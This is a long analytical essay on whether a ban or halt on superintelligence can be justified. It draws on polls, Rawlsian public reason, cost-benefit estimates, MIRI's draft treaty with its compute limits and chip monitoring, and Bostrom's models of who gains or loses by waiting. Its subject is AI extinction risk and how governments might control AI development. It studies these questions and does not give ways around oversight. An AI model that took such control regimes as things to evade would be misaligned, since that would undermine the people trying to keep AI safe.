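The institute released a poll with its statement. The polling firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents say such AI would bring enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

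When asked how people should develop superintelligence, 30% of respondents said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute.) Together these groups make up the 64% in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Nearly half of the 64% wanted a permanent ban, which is more than the statement asks for. Only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. But his 95% includes people with no clear view and people content to leave the matter to normal business processes. Bryson Gillette put the share of adults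 who favour either normal business processes or full speed at 16%.

A poll with a different sponsor, reported with its full wording in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), found a similar level of support for a milder proposal. The pollster told 1,509 American adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary halt to work on AI that does most tasks better than people, to last until governments had brought in stronger regulations, and asked whether they supported the idea. About 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure. Mentioning experts but no opponents may have raised support somewhat. Supporting a pause until regulations are in place also does not imply supporting one until there is a scientific consensus, which could take much longer.

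### Why almost any value needs survivors

Leech, in *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), sets out the case for treating survival as a neutral reason. He imagines someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. Nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead, so this person has a reason to prevent extinction. The same argument applies to someone who cares only about friendship, knowledge or religion. Leech borrows a list of more than a hundred values that could replace art in the argument, including abundance, wisdom, crime, greed and idolatry.

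An argument of this form passes the test for neutrality of justification because nobody has to judge the art lover's life better or worse than the monk's. Leech grants that the end of the world would obviously be bad from many points of view. To show that preventing it is the most important thing to do, one would also need to show that extinction is fairly likely to happen fairly soon and that people can do something about it. He gave his argument 70% confidence.

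One reader pointed out that the argument can also be reversed. Extinction would end all suffering, cruelty and injustice, so someone who cares above all about ending those things has a reason to welcome it. Leech answered that few people have this as their primary aim. The reader was not convinced, and thought people agree more about what is bad than about what is good.

A more modest version avoids the problem by separating the process of dying out from the absence of people afterward. If an AI killed everyone, it would cause great suffering and cut more than eight billion lives short. Nearly everybody thinks that would be bad, including most people who think the world would be better off without us.

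Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad apart from the deaths involved. Derek Parfit thought a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also take away humanity's whole future. Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in humanity ending because people chose not to have children. A government that wants a reason both men could accept should appeal to the deaths a catastrophe would cause.

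### The exceptions

Even some antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence and so look like the clearest exception, could support the imaginary AI law if its purpose was to prevent mass death, though not if it was to keep the species going for ever. David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, condemns killing and wants humanity to end only through people ceasing to have children. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out". A very few radical environmentalists have called for killing everyone, but neither Rawls nor Patten thinks a state has to accommodate a view so hostile to other people.

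Some believers trust the future to God. In the discussion under Leech's essay, a Christian reader suggested that the distant future might be partly God's task, so Christians should worry somewhat less about extinction than atheists do. The reader found the question extremely hard and did not claim that extinction was unimportant. Leech replied that God might work through ordinary human effort, in which case believers are not excused from making that effort. Moore, Kim and Benanti evidently saw no conflict between their faith and signing.

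Leech exempts from his argument anyone who thinks that responsibilities to family and neighbours outweigh those to any number of distant strangers, and anyone who thinks morality is about acting justly oneself rather than producing as much justice as possible in the world. But these exemptions concern what a person should work on, and a state needs less from its citizens than that. A mother who puts her own children first has no duty to become a safety researcher, but she wants somebody to keep her children alive. She is more likely to object to the sacrifices required than to the goal, especially if she has to make them for the sake of people who will live in a thousand years.

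People who would welcome AI successors are the hardest exception, because a survival-first law forbids what they most want to do. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Under definitions like these, machines could replace our species entirely and it would not count as human extinction, so two people might sign the 2023 statement and mean different things by it.

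The engineer may hold such a view. She presumably does not want anybody killed, so she shares the parliament's reason to that extent. But if members say that *Homo sapiens* must never give way to anything else, they take a side on the central question of her life, and the law's justification is no longer neutral.

### How much is survival worth?

People need to be alive to pursue what they value, but it does not follow that they should value survival above everything else. We need food to enjoy music, but that does not mean a country should spend its whole budget on farming. Mountaineers accept some danger for the sake of climbing, and people have died for their religion or their country's independence. Humanity's survival matters much more than one climber's, but governments rarely face a straight choice between survival and extinction. They have to decide how much income or liberty to give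 up for a somewhat lower risk, and people choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would have to decide that too.

The 2023 signatories placed extinction "alongside" other dangers and did not say how it ranks against liberty or prosperity. Americans do not seem to treat it as uniquely important either. When Bryson Gillette asked about possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, and 65% said the same about the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. About 23% thought extinction a bad reason, perhaps because they did not believe it would happen or found the question confusing.

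One reason to put survival first is how much extinction would prevent. If the future could contain trillions of happy people, then even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to outweigh almost anything that happens to us. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this reasoning in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the most influential approach in the field defines existential risk as the loss of humanity's future potential, so it depends on a view about which futures are worth having. They trace that view to transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings through technology, to longtermism, and to the utilitarian idea that more happy lives make a better world. They think the approach doesn't represent what most people believe, and they want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction.

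A government could avoid the whole dispute by using ordinary accounting. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that the longtermist argument proves too much. A government that took it seriously might build underground colonies to restart civilisation, and pay for them by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and the arts. They call this "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep its voters. Their alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety:

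1. They take estimates of risk over the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that these would lower the decade's risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
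3. By their definition such a catastrophe kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

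About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, and the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, would justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley think governments that followed this method consistently would reduce existential risk by almost as much as governments run by committed longtermists would.

This justification is about as neutral as one could hope for. It counts what people will pay to avoid dying, whatever they want to live for, and it requires no opinion about the distant future. Its weak point is the second step, the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that estimate by asking the reader to imagine many possible versions of our world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if the true reduction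 were below about 0.06 points.

The calculation also supports much less than a ban on superintelligence. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a longtermist policy, because people alive today might miss out on cures. A cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so it would not address the engineer's complaint about her share of the burden.

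### How likely does the danger have to be?

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. They add that researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that in a late-2022 survey of 327 people from the Association for Computational Linguistics, 36% considered a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war plausible.

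People seem to disagree about extinction risk more because they estimate the odds differently than because they value survival differently. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used an ensemble of language models to break down the arguments that guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* gave for their opinions about AI. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and evaluations, and compared optimists with pessimists. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with the dangers, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and there will be no second chance.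 Values and definitions mattered much more in disagreements about AI companionship than in those about existential risk.

Guests on one technology podcast do not represent humanity as a whole, and probably few of them were antinatalists or contemplative monks. Speakers also left many of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the study suggests that the people who argue most about extinction largely agree that it would be terrible.

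This does not make the reason public in Rawls's sense. Rawls held that when citizens discuss constitutional essentials and basic justice, they should rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". Forecasts of extinction are controversial. Read strictly, his limit would bar a government from citing them to defend any law that affected basic liberties, even if every citizen wanted to survive.

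The strict reading is awkward because the forecast that everything will be fine is also controversial. A government that does nothing is therefore relying on disputed science too, though it may not have to say so. It might do better to rely on the undisputed fact that many competent researchers think there is a serious chance of catastrophe and others disagree. But this fact does not determine what the government should do. Someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable and who should have to prove their case, and people's answers depend partly on how they feel about caution and progress. The 2025 signatories put the burden of proof on developers, since their proposed ban would last until scientists agreed that it was safe to lift it.

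### From a shared reason to a particular law

People who agree on the value and odds of survival may still disagree about how to secure it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collected the arguments that followed the 2025 statement. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought the statement was easy to sign only because it was vague. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that the coordination needed to stop them might be dreadful because it would give a global body essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, who agreed with Ball, treated the statement as a demand to stop AI altogether.

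Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz, who had signed, thought there must be options other than racing ahead or creating an all-powerful regulator. He thought people could show that they opposed the race before choosing an alternative.

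Tegmark is right that a demand can be reasonable before anyone has drafted the law. But his analogy also supports Ball, because the fairness of a child labour law depends a good deal on the age limit and on what happens to families who relied on the wages. Wanting to prevent extinction doesn't commit a person to any particular way of doing it. Ball might want to survive as much as Tegmark does and reject the ban for that reason, if he thinks an unchecked global authority is the greater danger.

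Public support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, recruited from opt-in online panels in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. When voters chose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% preferred the ban and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Many of them probably thought standards would achieve this, and a poll that offers only a ban or no regulation would count them as supporters of a ban.

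### Agreeing on what to do and not on why

People may not need to share a reason to agree on a policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure and leave their theoretical differences unresolved. They think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a common practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also describe the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, largely agreed on concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

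Stix and Maas wanted to bring together researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. Rules on surveillance or job automation might appeal to both groups, since these problems could grow as AI becomes more capable and leave society less able to cope with later dangers. Policymakers might also dismiss a divided field as a collection of interest groups.

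The 2023 statement is nearly the reverse of an incompletely theorised agreement. Its signatories shared a reason but no policy, whereas those who signed in 2025 agreed on a policy, at least in outline, for many different reasons. In the comments Hardin collected, Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that technology companies wanted to "turn us all into slop junkies", and Mark Beall, another signatory, wrote of "human hubris". Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, feared for the foundations of our common humanity.

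Some of these reasons clearly rest on conceptions of the good. Consensus theorists of public reason would set those aside and ask whether survival alone could justify the ban. Convergence theorists allow the mixture, as long as each person subject to the law has some good reason of their own to accept it.

The engineer might have no reason to support a ban. If she thinks the danger is small and sees nothing hubristic in building minds, 71,390 signatures do not give her a reason, just as the popularity of a state church does not give an atheist a reason to support it. A broad coalition does make it less likely that a ban merely serves one party or faith. But its members joined because they wanted the ban, and most of the people to whom they owe a justification did not join.

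### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics have also accused the signatories of distracting people from the harm AI already does. *Measuring the Machine* reports complaints that prominent signatories of the 2023 letters ignored pressing humanitarian and environmental problems, and that some hoped to shut out their competitors. If the complaint about distraction is right, a statement with a neutral reason still affects groups unevenly, because people who suffer from biased algorithms or lose their jobs to AI now would get less help.

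The Center for AI Safety anticipated this in 2023. Its press release called it "crucial" to address negative impacts people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. These comments show what the organisers intended, but not what effect they had.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

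The sample was large, and the result counts against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up. But survey respondents can easily worry about two things, while legislative time and funding are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on facial recognition, and a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between grants. The experiments measured opinions after people had read some headlines, so they cannot show how years of such coverage affect legislative time or funding. Researchers would have to follow hearings, bills and grants over several years, and estimate how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. That baseline is hard to establish, because a surge of interest in AI could bring more money and time to both causes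 while still favouring one.

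## A worldwide halt to superintelligence: who loses by waiting

The signatories of the 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence but did not describe the ban in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has gone much further. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want governments to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would do much of this.

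The preamble warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor", which nearly everyone can accept as a reason to act. But a halt would postpone any good that superintelligence might do. If it could cure cancer and reverse ageing, some people who would have benefited would die during the wait, most of them already old or ill.

### What the treaty would stop

*An International Agreement* has to define its target before it can ban it. The definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will be that capable, so the treaty limits the amount of computation instead. Engineers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a computer performs while it trains a model.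 The limits are:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the training run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times as much.
- People may keep using models that already exist, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

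To enforce these limits, governments would track the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure the power supply and rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. A cluster of 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level, so small unmonitored clusters would pose little danger. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and inspect sites at short notice. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facility.

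The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, in three years a job that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one, and within about five years a home computer could do it. The engineer who wants to build new minds would therefore lose much of her research as well as her large computers.

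Patients would lose less, because the draft encourages research on narrow uses of AI such as diagnosis and drug discovery, and the technical body that runs the treaty could approve medical training runs even above the 10²⁴ limit. Doctors could also keep using existing models to answer their questions. MIRI's researchers allowed this partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence, but they warned that more capable models would be harder to monitor.

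The treaty has no end date, and its drafters expect the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it when researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Member countries would hold a review conference every three years. Only the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, could amend the treaty, and both would have to agree.

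None of the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compensates people who lose by waiting or sets out how to share the benefits of AI. The preamble mentions preserving access to those benefits, and an appendix suggests that countries might pool resources at an early stage. The commentary notes that the US government would have to pay the owners of any chips it seized. It also cites a centre that found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists as a precedent for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs, but it offers nothing comparable for patients.

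### Forty years or 1,400

Nick Bostrom, a founder of the study of existential risk, argued in 2003 that even a very long delay to technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. That argument counted everyone who might live in the future, whereas his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will presumably die too.

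His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
2. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. If the risk never rises, the average remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400 years.
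3. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Expected remaining life after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years if *x* is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% figure concerns average lifespans under these assumptions, and Bostrom does not recommend that governments accept such a risk. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and his later models account for this.

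The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's children, who would survive her death in an operation but not a failed launch. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want, including Haggstrom's own wish for future generations to exist. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He has no survey to support this, but it seems likely that many people would refuse risks far below Bostrom's 97%.

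Bostrom says that his is only one perspective, and he warned in his introduction to the online version that other important factors would affect the best date. Haggstrom thinks this caveat lets Bostrom make a reckless case and disown it when challenged. The criticism has some merit. The abstract concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a minister could easily take as advice. Bostrom also calls it "clear" in one version of the paper that an early superintelligence would raise our life expectancy, but only "plausible" in another. However, philosophers often work out what follows from one moral consideration before weighing it against others, and Bostrom's subtitle specifies that the paper is about existing people.

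### How long is it worth waiting?

The main purpose of a halt is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom's fuller model includes this option, which a choice between now and never leaves out. In it, the average person has a one in 40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, but safety research removes a fixed percentage of the launch's remaining danger each year. The best time to launch is as soon as another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by waiting. The table gives the best wait if research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year.

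| Assumptions | Danger today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, and each added year matters less than the one before | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

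Long waits make sense in this model only if the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. When research removes only 1% of the danger each year, an immediate launch is best in the basic model even at a risk of 50%, because too many people would die during the wait while the danger barely fell.

Bostrom suspects that researchers will learn most about safety once they have a nearly finished system to study. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. MIRI's researchers want to stop much earlier. They argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a system developers hoped to study might already be uncontrollable or might speed up the creation of something worse. For a person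 with two years to live, the choice between these plans could determine whether she survives. But if MIRI is right about the danger, the late pause that would suit her would be unsafe for everyone.

People would also lose less by waiting if doctors found other ways to extend life. Bostrom calculates that if we knew the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. He does not estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, although it could change his answer more than many of the factors he models in detail. He doubts that less advanced AI would bring death rates down quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. This is reasonable, but the same delays could hold up a superintelligence's cures, and in his model death rates fall as soon as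 the launch succeeds.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier one. The old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if it fails.

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Prioritarians would usually shorten the wait, since the people who want superintelligence sooner tend to be worse off. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, though their younger populations narrow the gap.

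A weak point in the argument about poverty is its assumption that everyone gets the new medicine. Bostrom notes that people in the leading country might gain more than others but leaves this question aside. MIRI's researchers warn that, as things stand, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, in which case a poor person's extra centuries would depend on those few people's generosity. Unequal access has little effect on the result of the simple formula, because the 1,400 years a person could expect to live with the treatment outweigh almost anything else in the calculation. Even if a poor person has only a one in ten chance of getting the treatment, their expected life after a successful launch is 176 years and the highest acceptable risk is still 77%. The formula also cannot show whether governments would use a longer wait to arrange fairer access.

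It also isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young. An 85-year-old has few years left, but she has already had many more than a child. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of the same genetic condition, and a single dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, this makes people around 80 the worst off, since the young can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will.

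Another view leads to a much longer wait. On this "full cup" view, a life is full at about 70, so dying at 40 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. Superintelligence then has less to offer, because much of its promise is very long lives. The young also need the most protection, since a failed launch could kill them before 70, while the old have little to lose either way.

Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, all of which a superintelligence might relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even when they are ill. But an 85-year-old could value her next year as much as a 20-year-old values his and still have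 a weaker claim to it, because she has already had 65 more years. This argument doesn't assume that late years are worthless. Bioethicists use the term "fair innings" for the related idea that a person who dies young has missed a normal share of life, while someone who reaches old age has not.

### A ten-year wait, worked through

Age can sharply divide who gains and who loses by waiting, as an example with invented risks shows. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of safety research would reduce this to 5%. Consider a person who cares only about being alive after a successful launch. If the launch happens now, her chance is 80%. If it happens in ten years, she must first survive the wait, so her chance is 95% of her probability of living that long. Waiting improves her chance if that probability is above 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 84%, which corresponds to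 a yearly risk of death below about 1.7%.

Drawing on American life tables, which list the risk of death at each age, Bostrom puts the annual risk for healthy people in their early twenties at 0.05% to 0.08%. Their chance of surviving ten years is therefore about 99%. The example assumes that an 85-year-old has a one in four chance, but her choice would be the same for any chance below 84%.

| Person | Survives ten years | Reaches the new era if the launch is now | Reaches it if the launch is in ten years |
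|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| 85-year-old (assumed survival) | 25% | 80% | 24% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| Average person at the actual global death rate | About 92% | 80% | About 87% |

Over a wide range of risks, waiting is in the 20-year-old's interest but not the 85-year-old's. If waiting reduces the risk to 5%, the 20-year-old should want to wait whenever today's risk is above about 6%, but the 85-year-old should want to wait only if it is above 76%. MIRI's draft reports that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which is between those thresholds. So the 20-year-old and the 85-year-old could agree about every fact and forecast and still want different policies. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a launch now would almost certainly kill everyone, the conflict disappears, because the 85-year-old has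 hardly anything to gain from an early launch.

The last two rows of the table show a problem with Bostrom's average. His model gives everyone a 2.5% risk of death each year, or about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the population. The figures differ because he spreads each person's risk evenly over time, but most of it comes in old age. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short wait than his model implies. With the example's rate of safety progress, his formula gives a best wait of about two years at his death rate and about ten years at the actual one. On these numbers, a ten-year halt would be good for most people and very bad for a minority who are mainly old or seriously ill.

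The example ignores the years of ordinary life that the 20-year-old would lose if the launch failed, and the quality of life before and after a successful one. It also leaves out the chance that a war or pandemic could kill people during the halt. It assumes that cures arrive on the day of the launch, although an 85-year-old could easily die waiting for them. Ten years of research might also reduce the danger by much less than the example supposes, in which case the old would have waited for little benefit.

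It also leaves out concern for family. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel, because grandparents who would delay for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for theirs. The numbers partly support him. An early launch raises the 85-year-old's chance by 56 percentage points and lowers each 20-year-old grandchild's by 14. If she cared about each grandchild as much as about herself, she would still choose the early launch if she had three, but would wait if she had five. A grandchild who cared about her more than a quarter as much as about himself would also choose the early launch.

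But this covers only how people alive today feel about each other. In the 20% of cases where the launch fails, there are no later generations. A person who cares whether humanity continues therefore has another reason to wait, and caring about her grandparents doesn't cancel it.

### Who gets to decide?

Launching superintelligence risks the lives of more than eight billion people, unlike a heart operation, which the patient chooses for himself. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The 2025 statement sets a similar condition of strong public support.

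Majority consent is a much better basis for a launch than the decision of a few executives, but it does less to protect the minority. In the worked example most people gain from waiting, so a vote would probably go against the 85-year-old, just as it might go against the followers of a small religion. Nobody has proposed asking the world's patients for their consent before starting a halt.

The two policies differ morally, though, because a government that launches superintelligence exposes the 20-year-old to a danger he would not otherwise face, while one that waits leaves the 85-year-old with the illnesses she already has. Most people think putting someone in danger needs a stronger justification than leaving them without a possible rescue. This favours waiting when the two policies' risks are similar, but it does not show that her loss is unimportant.

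Bostrom also worries that a halt might never end. If the people in charge are neither very old nor very sick, they will have reason to prefer another decade of research, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is especially likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. The MIRI treaty's ban on research makes a permanent halt more likely, although it also addresses another of his fears, that progress in chips and algorithms during a pause would cause an explosive advance as soon as the pause ended.

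### A complaint about fairness

Most people who lose by waiting lose because of their age, health or income. None of these is a conception of the good, so their complaint is mainly about fairness. The halt protects everyone, but these people lose years they might have had.

The halt would affect people unevenly, depending on their conceptions of the good. Someone who hopes above all to overcome ageing would lose more than an equally old neighbour who believes that a natural death completes a life. The government's reply to those who lose could also fail to be neutral. If officials told the 85-year-old that seventy years are enough for anybody, they would be judging her idea of a good life to be mistaken. They would make a similar error if they launched early on the ground that everybody ought to want 1,400 years. The fair innings argument is closer to neutral because it concerns how many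 years people get and leaves them to decide what the years are for.

The strength of the complaint depends on whether the halt is compared with the present or with an immediate launch. Under the halt, the 85-year-old keeps the life expectancy and medical care she has now, but she loses most of the chance of a much longer life that an immediate launch would give her. She could have that chance only if everyone else took a 20% risk of death, and it is hard to see why she would be entitled to that. She can more reasonably ask that the halt last no longer than safety requires, and that the people it protects do something for those who lose by waiting.

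### What could offset the loss

Medical research is the most obvious candidate. Governments could put some of the money saved on giant training runs into research on the diseases of old age, and the treaty's technical body could make medical AI easy to approve. The treaty already allows such exceptions, so this would not weaken the halt much, provided that inspectors could tell a drug-discovery model from a general-purpose one. Successful medical research would also make a longer wait less harmful for everyone. Spending more on alignment research would help by shortening the halt.

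People in the richest countries live decades longer than people in the poorest without any help from superintelligence, so much of that difference must come from things that already exist, such as clean water, vaccines and hospitals. A coalition of governments that asked poor people to wait for future medicine could help them sooner by paying for more of the medicine available now. That benefit would be much more certain than a share in a technology that a handful of people might control.

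A fixed review date would address the fear of an endless halt. The treaty's conferences every three years partly do this, but the restrictions continue unless both the United States and China agree to relax them. With an expiry date, the halt would lapse unless both agreed to renew it. MIRI's researchers would have good reason to object, because a diplomatic quarrel could then end the halt while the danger was as great as ever. A safer arrangement would keep the halt in force but require the Executive Council to publish, at every review, its estimate of the remaining danger, the number of deaths it attributes to waiting, and the evidence that would persuade it to end the halt. Old and seriously ill people could have their own representatives at the conference.

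None of this would do much for the 85-year-old in the example, who would probably die before the third review. Research that begins now may not produce a treatment in her lifetime either. Most of what governments could give her in time is better care of kinds that doctors already know how to provide.

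## Nuclear non-proliferation and AI chip export rules: unequal terms for countries

MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a halt that they would expect every other country to observe. Governments have accepted unequal terms before, in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. People who want to stop dangerous AI from spreading often use it as a model. Its preamble begins with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war", a reason to act that a communist government and a Catholic monarchy could both accept. But the treaty gives its members two very different sets of duties.

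### Five countries and the rest

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, but they may keep their own. All other members promise never to acquire any, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

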